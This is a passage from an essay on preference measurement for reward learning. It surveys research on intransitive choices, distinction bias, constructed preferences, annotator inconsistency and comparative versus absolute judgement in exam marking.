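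To test whether people behave like this, Tversky made five gambles, running in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). The average winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so the prizes of neighbouring gambles were easier to compare than their chances. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose initial choices fitted the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student compared every pair 20 times.

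Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. Another student described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards. He said he went by the prize when two gambles were close together and by the chance of winning when they were far apart, and he did not think this could make his choices intransitive.

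The cycles depended on how the gambles' probabilities and prizes were spaced. When Tversky tried the gambles on 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern. Only six did when he made the steps in probability larger, and eight when he made the steps in prize money smaller. He did not think the rule was irrational, because it saves effort and usually gives a good result, provided that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". Reward learning may not meet that condition, because training searches for answers that earn a high reward, including any that annotators' shortcuts overvalue.

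Tversky also explained why comparison should produce cycles when rating does not. If a person values each option as a whole and then compares the totals, her preferences will be transitive because the totals are numbers. She can instead take the attributes one by one, decide how much each difference counts, and add up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this second method guarantees transitivity only if the weight she gives each difference is exactly proportional to its size. Ignoring small differences breaks that condition, and so does treating a doubled difference as more than twice as important. He argued that people would use the first method when they see options one at a time and the second when they see them attribute by attribute, but his experiments did not compare the two displays.

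### Cycles without cyclical preferences

Four decades later, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, replied that a cycle in someone's majority choices does not show that the person's preferences were ever cyclical. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places. She teaches beside the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, beside the library (B) on Wednesdays and opposite the coffee shop (C) on Fridays, and she always picks the nearer place. Her rankings on those days are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her majority choices form a cycle although her preferences were transitive every day.

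Mixtures of this kind still have limits. If every choice comes from some strict ranking, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's figures add up to exactly 1, so she passes. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majority choices contain no cycle, but his total is 1.1. He chooses C over A 30% of the time, and any ranking with C above A must also put B above A or C above B. He makes each of those two choices only 10% of the time, so a mixture of rankings could put C above A at most 20% of the time and cannot produce his choices.

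When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six fell outside the limits, but only one by more than sampling error could explain. They also point out that Iverson and Falmagne had corrected Tversky's own statistical test in 1985 and found one significant violation instead of five. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices per pair. One person violated the limits significantly, in two of the three sets, for a total of two violations in 54 sets of choices, about what chance would produce. In simulations, the test detected 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that break the limits, though it may be less sensitive to small violations.

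Butler and Pogrebna (2018) did later find cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, they designed lotteries on the same principle as Efron's dice and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences that vary. Cyclical preferences therefore seem possible, but the best evidence for them comes from options that researchers designed to produce them.

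The reply is a better defence of people's rationality than of comparison data. Developers pool choices from many annotators and occasions, and the pooled choices can contain a cycle even if every annotator was transitive each time. Suppose three annotators hold the adviser's three orders. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no single set of scores can match the majorities. If they instead rate the answers, giving 3 to their favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, all three answers average 2. This tie is coherent, but a developer who sees only the averages will not learn that the annotators disagreed.

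### Several orders in one language model

Developers often replace the human annotator with an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for cycles in the choices of seven models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models compared city populations, the half-lives of radioactive isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the instructions and with the two items in both orders.

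Their test asks whether one fixed quality per item, plus independent random noise, could have produced the choices:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate against all the others.
2. For every three items, measure how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A should beat C at least 70% of the time but does so only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.
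3. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability of winning. The curve can take any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the probability.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from that curve and check whether the real shortfall is larger than the simulated ones.

The average shortfall was above the simulated level in nearly every case. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues ran the test separately for each wording and presentation order, so differences in wording or order did not explain it. The excess varied greatly in size. It was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

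Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model holds several orderings, each of them transitive, like the adviser with three classrooms. For each comparison, their mixture model draws one ordering at random, according to fixed weights. It then chooses between the two items using the Bradley–Terry model for that ordering or, with some probability, a coin flip. To test this, they hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and there was little or no gain on jokes and populations.

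The adviser's choices show why several orderings can predict better than one. She prefers each place to the next two-thirds of the time, but a single Bradley–Terry scale has to give all three places the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. A mixture of her three orders predicts all three figures correctly. With 50 items, the mixture can also learn from the observed pairs which items tend to be ranked high or low together, and so predict unobserved pairs. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human choices in the moral dilemmas, the main ordering, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them.

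The evidence for several orderings is weaker than the evidence against one ordering with simple noise. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture was practically a single ordering, yet the choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulations did, so something other than multiple orderings must explain those violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between items could look like a mixture, and their test uses average win rates, which only approximate underlying quality. The orderings also don't always represent points of view. Denver was the third-largest city in the set in two of the orderings found for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 41st in the main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference in values. The study shows that comparisons can contain structured contradictions, but it collected no ratings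 of the same items, so it doesn't show that asking for comparisons caused them.

### Differences that only a comparison reveals

A perfectly transitive set of comparisons could still give the wrong order for people who see one answer. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group considered four outcomes together (no buyers, 80, 160 or 240) and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. Four other groups each considered one outcome and rated how they would feel. For the outcomes with buyers, the average ratings were:

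| Buyers | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw the outcomes together rated having 240 buyers 5.20 points higher than having 80. Between groups that each saw only one outcome, the difference was 0.72 points and not statistically significant. Hsee and Zhang call this the distinction bias: people who compare options overestimate how much the difference between them will matter to someone who experiences only one.

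In Hsee and Zhang's account, a person who sees a single value can tell whether it is good or bad but not how good or how bad. Her rating changes sharply around a reference point, such as zero buyers, and little on either side of it. In joint evaluation, she can compare the values, so her ratings rise more evenly. The bias should therefore affect differences of degree, such as 80 buyers against 160, but not differences of kind, such as no buyers against 80. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the poem study and found both parts of this pattern. They also repeated a second experiment by Hsee and Zhang. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, classes the overall outcome as mixed.

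This explanation extends Hsee's work on dictionaries, in which seeing a second dictionary improved people's judgement, but it draws the opposite conclusion about comparison. In the poem study, the weak response to a lone number is how people expect to feel, and the comparison misleads them.

Comparison could also exaggerate small differences in reward learning, because users normally receive only one answer. An annotator who sees two answers side by side may choose the one with nine examples over the one with seven, or the one with the slightly warmer opening, even though a user would be equally satisfied with either one alone. The comparison may also magnify a difference in a distractor feature, such as a confident tone. Hsee and Zhang's theory gives less reason to worry about a pair in which one program runs and the other crashes, because a user would notice that difference without a comparison.

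However, a user can be satisfied with a bad answer, like the car buyer whose list left out unpaid loans. The distinction bias therefore counts against comparisons only when developers' goal is to improve the user's own experience of the answer.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally that neither separate nor joint evaluation deserves automatic trust. In *On preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), he argues that people making joint evaluations may give too much weight to the features that a comparison makes easy to assess. A Marginal Revolution blog post about his argument, also titled *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), gives two cases with different results. In the first, which resembles the dinnerware experiment, people who see only one package of baseball cards tend to value ten good cards more highly than ten good cards plus three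 poor ones, while people who see both packages rightly prefer the larger one.

In the second case, one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor offence, while the other would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. The candidate with the clean record tends to do better when voters evaluate the two separately, but the one who would create more jobs tends to do better when voters evaluate them together. There is no special reason to think the joint judgement is correct. The number of jobs gains influence because voters can compare it across candidates, but this comparison does not help them decide how much a conviction should matter.

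Sunstein adds that people can manipulate both kinds of evaluation. Sellers have a reason to display a product beside a rival if it is better on a feature that is hard to judge alone, and to show it by itself if it merely lacks visible faults. In annotation, the choice of pairs can influence judgments in a similar way, even if nobody intends it. Length can decide a comparison only if the two answers differ in length. The weight that annotators give to length, and so the reward for it, may then depend on which answers the developers happened to pair.

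### Order without size

Suppose annotators choose the better answer every time, without noise, cycles or bias. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that developers could still end up with the wrong policy, because choices do not show how much each improvement is worth. The proof needs only two prompts and two policies:

| | Prompt 1: what dose of this drug is safe? | Prompt 2: write a thank-you letter |
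|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | Correct dose | Plain letter |
| Policy 2 | Wrong dose | Polished letter |

1. A developer must pick one of the two policies, which behave identically on every other prompt.
2. On the first prompt, annotators choose Policy 1's answer. On the second, they choose Policy 2's.
3. Suppose the developer runs a health service and values the correct dose at 100 and the polish at 1. Policy 1 is better by 99.
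4. Suppose instead that the developer sells a tool for writing fiction, and values the correct dose at 1 and the polish at 5. Policy 2 is better by 4.
5. Both developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they collect exactly the same comparisons. Any training method that uses only those comparisons must give both the same policy, and one of them gets the wrong one.

More choices wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same two verdicts. The example assumes that no available policy gives both the correct dose and the polished letter. If one did, comparisons would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that training forces such trade-offs, since a model has limited capacity and developers restrict how far it can move from its starting point. They tracked the loss on 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains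 the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt never changes which policy is best. Developers therefore need to know only how much better one answer is than another, on a scale that means the same thing for every prompt. They don't need the absolute quality of each answer, which ratings provide and comparisons don't.

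### Can comparisons reveal size?

When annotators disagree, the rate of disagreement gives information about the size of the difference between two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that wins 60% of the time leads by 0.41, and one that wins 95% of the time leads by 2.94. In the example of the two prompts, every annotator made the same choices, so there was no disagreement from which to estimate the size.

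Inferring the size of the gap in quality between two items from how often one beats the other requires several assumptions. One is that the noise in annotators' judgments is equally large for every pair, because a win rate measures the gap only relative to the noise. In the Thurstone model, a gap of 0.6 with noise of 0.5 gives an 80% win rate, and so does a gap of 1.2 with noise of 1. Suppose annotators without medical training pick the correct dose 60% of the time, because most of them are guessing, but reject a misspelled letter 95% of the time. The fitted reward would then give the misspelling about seven times as much weight as the dose.

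Annotators must also disagree often enough for choice frequencies to show how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare an obvious spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the frequencies would be almost the same. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, so they don't show the frequencies. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but it then learns how widely people agree about a kind of difference, not how much the difference matters.

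In a graded comparison, annotators also report how much better one answer is than the other. An annotator who marks the correct dose "much better" and the polished letter "slightly better" provides the information that the two developers in the proof lacked. To use the grades for trade-offs, though, developers must assume that "much better" means the same amount for a letter as for a dose, and they must decide how many slight improvements equal one large one. The scale also has a top grade, so an annotator who gives it to an answer that is merely far clearer cannot give a higher one to an answer that might save a life. Some problems of single-item ratings also return. An annotator's general strictness still cancels out within a pair, but a habit of using extreme grades does not.

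Little is known about the value of these grades. Wang and colleagues found that giving strong preferences more weight made their reward model slightly more accurate on RewardBench, but that benchmark tests only whether the model scores the better answer higher, not whether the size of the gap is right.

Whitfill and Slocum propose having labellers choose the better of two answers and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Training then fits the difference between the two rewards to that amount, using squared error. If the value of money rises in proportion to the amount, an improvement worth $5 should count as much as five worth $1. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs this way and reported that it took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers rescaled each labeller's amounts to allow for differences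 in how freely people spend hypothetical money.

In their most direct test, two policies differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which policy she preferred overall. DPO trained on her choices favoured a policy she liked at least as much as the other in 83% of 401 cases, compared with 90% for a version trained on how large she said each preference was. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version trained on preference sizes favoured an acceptable policy 92% of the time, and the version trained on choices did so 33% of the time. Choices alone were therefore usually good enough, but the size of a preference mattered in the minority of cases where it changed which policy was favoured.

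With full training on the real labels, the gain from training on amounts appeared mainly in important cases. The models trained on choices and on amounts gave the labellers' preferred answer about equally often (51.1% and 51.6%), but when Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the stated amount, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%. When answers differed only in style, training on choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. In a further experiment, the model trained on amounts earned 50% more reward. This is weaker evidence for collecting amounts from people, because the same kind of automatic scorer supplied both the amounts and the choices, and the amounts contained no human error.

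These results are evidence against yes-or-no choices but not against showing two answers together, since the labellers saw both answers when they named a price. The results do not favour ordinary single-item ratings either. Whitfill and Slocum reject basic rating scales for this purpose because a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. The prices they use instead also depend on whether the answers are shown together. Hsee's students priced dictionaries in dollars too, and their offers changed when they saw both books. Similarly, a labeller who sees two answers may offer money for a ninth example that a user who sees only one answer would not miss.

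## The view that neither method is the source, because preferences form when people are asked

Both views so far assume that an annotator already has an opinion about which answer is better, and that one of the protocols distorts it. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein and the decision researcher John Payne thought that people often have no such opinion until someone asks for one, and then work it out from whatever considerations come to mind. Slovic set out this idea in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*. If this is right, a rating and a comparison can conflict without either being a bad measurement, because there was no settled preference to measure.

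Lambert makes a similar point about reward learning. He says annotators' preferences drift during and after labelling, which is a problem for developers who collect a judgement once and train on it repeatedly.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The founding case is a 1971 study in which Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people would choose one of two bets and then put a higher price on the other. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and the other a 30% chance of $30, so that both pay $9 on average. A person might choose the first because she will probably win something. But if asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she might say $8 for the first and $12 for the second, which implies that she should have chosen the second.

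A common explanation is scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to whatever matches the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so a person who names one focuses more on the prize than on the chance of winning it. On the constructed-preference view, neither response is her true preference, because she had no fixed weights for the prize and the odds beforehand. Each question led her to weigh them differently.

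This reversal differs from the one in Hsee's dictionary experiment, where students named a price in both conditions and only the display changed. In the classic gambling experiment, people choose between two bets shown together but price each one separately, so the display and the response change at the same time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) reports two experiments that varied them separately. Whether they chose or named a selling price, people who saw the bets one at a time favoured the riskier bet, and people who saw them in pairs favoured the safer one. The classic reversal therefore disappeared when the display was held constant. This result supports evaluability, and it suggests that the reversal first used to argue for constructed preferences may instead be evidence against separate evaluation.

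Other experiments have produced a reversal by changing only how people respond. In one from *Why Context Influences Preferences*, people saw two house-cleaning offers. One covered three services and was available tomorrow, and the other covered six but was not available for four weeks. The larger offer was preferred by 35% of people who chose between the two, but 100% of people who said what they would pay for each valued it more. Everyone saw both offers together, so the display cannot explain the difference. A developer who replaces single-item ratings with pairwise comparisons changes both the display and the response, and either could alter the order of preference.

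### Responses without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to the data that developers use for training. They argue that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, and they sort responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What the annotator is doing | What developers should do |
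|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without any opinion, because the task demands an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the response with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the answer or misunderstanding the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it |

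The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they expect preferences to be less stable on questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

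They looked for evidence in two existing datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the answers by moving a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show people the number. At the start of a conversation, each person saw up to four models' answers on one screen. In later turns, they saw two answers from the model they had scored highest. PRISM therefore combines a rating scale with joint evaluation, so it cannot be used to study how people rate an answer they see on its own.

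For the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to score 150 requests a user might send an AI system, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Each person rated all the requests in a random order. These scores are closer to single-item ratings, but people were judging requests, not a model's answers.

### Gaps of fifteen points

Ghafouri and colleagues called two scores inconsistent if the same person gave them to similar items and they differed by at least 15 points. They used a language model to measure how similar two requests were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice.

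| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with a gap of 15 or more | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM rate is uncertain. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, and they do not explain the difference. They also matched items by request, so the two answers in a pair could differ and may deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

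For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 cases in which the request, the answer and the model were the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

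The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so we cannot tell from them how often people change their scores when they see the same answer again. Some of the gaps may also have a simpler cause. Kirk and colleagues found a spike in the scores at exactly 50, where the slider sits if nobody moves it, and several of the published examples include a 50. In later turns, both answers on the screen came from the same model and could have been identical. If they were, a person who scored one 100 and ignored the other would appear to have changed her mind.

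The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues decided whether a case was a non-attitude by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons came from just seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two requests in three of the pairs to have the same meaning, and expected one request to be more harmful in each of the other four. For the equivalent pairs, 70.8% of people gave the two requests scores within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% gave them scores more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request. For the other four pairs, 7.9% of people scored the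 request expected to be less harmful more than 15 points higher.

These results make the overall PluriHarms rate of 35.7% weaker evidence of inconsistency. In the four pairs that were meant to differ, 27% of people scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. These cases, about 106 in total, make up nearly half of the 240 listed as "inconsistent" in the table, even though a careful annotator should have scored the requests this way.

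### What noise alone would produce

The remaining gaps could appear even if people have settled views, because a person with a firm opinion will not put a slider in exactly the same place twice. Ghafouri and colleagues say they chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. If those differences are normally distributed around zero, about 32% of them will exceed 15 points in either direction by chance. Noise with a standard deviation of only 10.6 points (15/√2) in each score is enough to produce this.

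In the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of the gaps were larger than 15 points, a rate that noise of this size could explain. It cannot explain the largest gaps, because it would produce gaps of more than 30 points only about 5% of the time, and 16.7% of the observed gaps were that large. Inattention may explain some of the excess. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed attention checks, but someone who passes three checks can still misread a request.

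The averages help to separate random swings from an effect of wording:

| Equivalent pair | Average scores | People with a gap above 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of people changed their scores sharply between the two security requests, but in both directions, so the averages hardly moved. A reward model trained on these scores would learn almost the same value for both versions. For the reactor requests, the wording shifted the average by 15 points, and collecting more scores would not remove that difference. One would expect this shift if people form their judgements from whatever stands out in the text. But it appeared in only one of the three pairs, and a single researcher decided that the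 versions were equivalent. One reactor version mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which a reader might reasonably consider less worrying.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who scored two pairs of reworded requests. The average score shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but only one shift was statistically significant (p = .025). With so few people, the survey adds little evidence.

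### What filtering annotators changes

According to the abstract by Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out inconsistent annotators "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts" and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but their detailed results support smaller effects.

To measure consistency, they grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they then divided the variance of her scores within a theme by the variance of random sets of her scores of the same size. A ratio of 1 means that her scores vary as much within the theme as they do across unrelated requests. The more consistent annotators, those with ratios below the median, gave scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than the others. If the two halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall average by half that gap, or 6.6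 points.

For the harm labels, they repeatedly drew five annotators at random and called a request harmful if the majority scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published number may come from adding the two, which gives 28, or 18.7%. If so, 11 of the 28 changes came from dropping the more consistent annotators.

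The ratio may not measure unsettled opinions. For example, one annotator might score every request about child safety above 90, while another gives 10 to a parent who asks about warning signs of abuse and 95 to a request that would help an abuser. The second annotator has a higher ratio and a lower average score, even though she is the one who distinguishes between the requests. Li and colleagues wrote requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so annotators could notice such differences. This could explain why annotators with higher ratios rated requests as less harmful (r = −.65), even if every annotator's opinions were stable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

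### Instability in both protocols

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed no pairwise comparisons, so their results cannot show that the choice of protocol is unimportant. But the constructed-preference view makes two predictions that distinguish it from views that blame one protocol. If people have no settled view of two answers, they should often change their responses when asked again, whether they are rating or comparing. Switching protocols should also not improve matters, because it would replace one set of passing considerations with another.

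Some evidence supports the first prediction. The California readers usually changed their marks after a year, and Tversky's students did not always choose the same gamble from a pair. But ordinary noise would also produce such changes, so neither result shows that people had no underlying preference.

A direct test of both predictions would ask the same annotators to rate and compare the same answers, then do both again some weeks later. The test should include pairs in which one answer is clearly better and pairs in which the choice depends on taste or values. If the constructed-preference view is right, both protocols will give stable results for the clear pairs and unstable results for the others. Repeating items need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of each annotator's items, with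 at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat.

Unstable responses can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that developers can defensibly train on it. But her choice may depend on something the model should not learn, such as the order of the answers. Repeating the question reveals this only if the developers change the order or wording.

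### Better and worse ways to form a preference

Even if people form their preferences when asked, some ways of asking may give them better information. Hsee's students had probably never thought about what a set of dishes with some broken pieces was worth. Those who saw both sets constructed their preferences just as much as those who saw only one, but they could use a relevant fact, what the two sets had in common.

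A protocol can also bring in information from outside the task. *Why Context Influences Preferences* argues that people who name a price think of what similar things cost, which makes them less sensitive to how the options are presented. In one experiment, people considered two macarons delivered soon or three delivered a week later. When the researchers moved both deliveries about a year later, the share of people who chose three rose from 43% to 88%. Among people who named prices instead, the share who put a higher price on three rose only from 76% to 88%. The paper reports the same general pattern across 22 studies, provided that the options differ in something that affects market prices, such as quantity.

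Steadier preferences are not always better informed. Someone who prices the two cleaning offers by the going rate may forget that she needs a clean house tomorrow. Market prices also don't help much in judging whether an answer about abortion is balanced. Developers could give annotators other outside standards, such as a reliable source for checking facts. These would help most when annotators disagree because they lack information. Two people who know the same facts may still want different things from an answer about abortion, and showing them a second answer will not determine who is right.

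## Whether comparisons are more accurate than ratings

No answer key can settle a disagreement about an answer on abortion, but some other judgements can be checked against a known standard. Exam scripts have marks, cities are a known distance apart, and a mathematical proof is either valid or not. If seeing items one at a time distorts judgement, comparisons should match these standards more often than ratings do. Much of the evidence comes from English exam research, where the question affects how examiners mark.

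### Grading and comparing the same scripts

Senior examiners in England help set grade boundaries by deciding whether scripts with a given mark deserve a given grade. Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?*, tested how well they do this without seeing the marks. Five senior examiners in History and five in Physics looked at pairs of A-level scripts with all marks removed. The original marks in each pair differed by between 2 and 16. The examiners graded each script, said which of the two was better, and rated their confidence in both kinds of judgement from 1 to 3. No examiner saw a script twice. The History scripts took longer than planned, so a sixth examiner judged many of the remaining pairs at home.

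A grade counted as correct if it matched the script's original grade, and a comparison if it matched the order of the original marks:

| | History | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Grades correct | 38.7% | 24.9% |
| Comparisons correct | 66.1% | 77.8% |
| Grades correct when "very confident" | 52.0% | 70.4% |
| Comparisons correct when "very confident" | 74.6% | 87.9% |

These figures exaggerate the advantage of comparison, because a guess is right half the time between two scripts but only one time in six among six grades. A common correction is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), which gives 0 for pure guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. For History, the corrected figures are close, at 26% for grades and 32% for comparisons. For Physics, they are 10% and 56%. The correction is rough, since an examiner who suspected that all the scripts were good would have guessed among fewer grades and been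 right more often by chance, which would make the corrected accuracy of grades even lower.

Much of the remaining difference may come from rater offset. One Physics examiner gave the correct grade to only 11 of 180 scripts, yet put 78 of 90 pairs in the right order. Examiners' wrong grades were usually too low. A strict examiner who gives a C to an A script and a D to a B script makes two grading errors but still orders the scripts correctly. A fairer test would measure how often the grades put the two scripts in each pair in the right order, but Gill and Bramley did not report this.

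The examiners also had both scripts in front of them when they chose the grades, so they were rating in joint evaluation, as Wang and colleagues' annotators were when they scored pairs of model answers. The experiment compares two ways of judging scripts seen together, so it cannot show whether seeing only one script at a time makes judgement worse.

Comparisons also had limits. In Physics, accuracy mostly rose with the difference in marks and reached 80% at a difference of six marks. In History, it was 44% at two marks, which is below chance, and 75% at four. It then fell steadily to 60% at twelve marks before rising to 86% at sixteen. Gill and Bramley could not explain the fall. The figure for twelve marks is based on only about 25 pairs, so chance may explain part of the fall. The original marks may also be a poor standard for History, where examiners often disagree about long essays.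 If so, a comparison that contradicts the marks could be the better judgement.

### Better judgements, or more of them?

Exam researchers who use comparisons typically collect many judgements of each script and combine them with a statistical model, whereas a script in an ordinary exam usually gets one mark. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, asked whether this explains why comparisons do well. They used 150 English essays by students taking GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England sit at about 16. One group of examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, and 17 others had each marked all of them. Benton and Gallacher then turned the marks into artificial comparisons:

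1. Take a pair of essays that a judge in the real comparison study had seen.
2. Look up the marks that one of the 17 markers gave to those two essays.
3. Treat the essay with the higher mark as the winner, and choose at random if the marks are equal.
4. Repeat this for every pair, using a different marker in place of each judge, and fit the same statistical model as for the real comparisons.

The measure of accuracy was how well each set of scores predicted the students' results in English Language coursework and in English Literature. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and the results put the students in exactly the same order.

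| Method | Judgements per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, standardised for each marker | 1 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two standardised marks | 2 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Artificial comparisons made from marks | 13.4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

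Real comparisons predicted the other results better than a single mark did, but no better than the artificial comparisons, which came from people who had never been asked to compare anything. Two standardised marks predicted the other results about as well as 13 comparisons and took less time. Benton and Gallacher estimated seven minutes per mark and three and a half per comparison, or 14 minutes per essay for the two marks and 23.5 for the comparisons. The people making comparisons also had more experience with this exam paper, which should have helped them.

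Each correlation covers only about 120 students, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, and essays in other subjects might give different results. Still, the study is good evidence that putting two essays side by side does not by itself improve judgement. The artificial comparisons keep one advantage of real ones, because both marks in a pair come from the same marker and her severity cancels out. Developers could get that benefit from ratings by having the same annotator score every answer to a given question. They can rely less on repeated judgements, because most preference datasets contain only one choice per pair.

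Holmes, Black and Morin also found little difference in *Rank ordering versus marking*, a 2017 study by the exams regulator Ofqual. For each of three history questions, 12 to 15 examiners ranked 60 answers by quality, using a few sample answers to define the scale. Teams of six to eight examiners had marked the answers in the usual way, and some of them also did the ranking. The average correlation with the principal examiner was 0.59 for an individual examiner's ranking and 0.57 for an individual examiner's marks (p = .50). Most of the rankers had not marked this paper before, whereas the markers had, so the study may underestimate the accuracy of ranking. Rankers who had marked it before agreed more closely with the principal examiner (0.66, against 0.58 for the rest), but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

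### Why reliability figures can mislead

The same history examiners also compared the answers in pairs, and the resulting scale had a reliability of 0.87 or 0.88. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers and not error. The figure looks far better than the average correlation of 0.53 between two markers, but it describes the pooled judgements of the whole group. Pooling marks has the same effect. If the marks of any two markers correlate at r, the average of k markers has a reliability of

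k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

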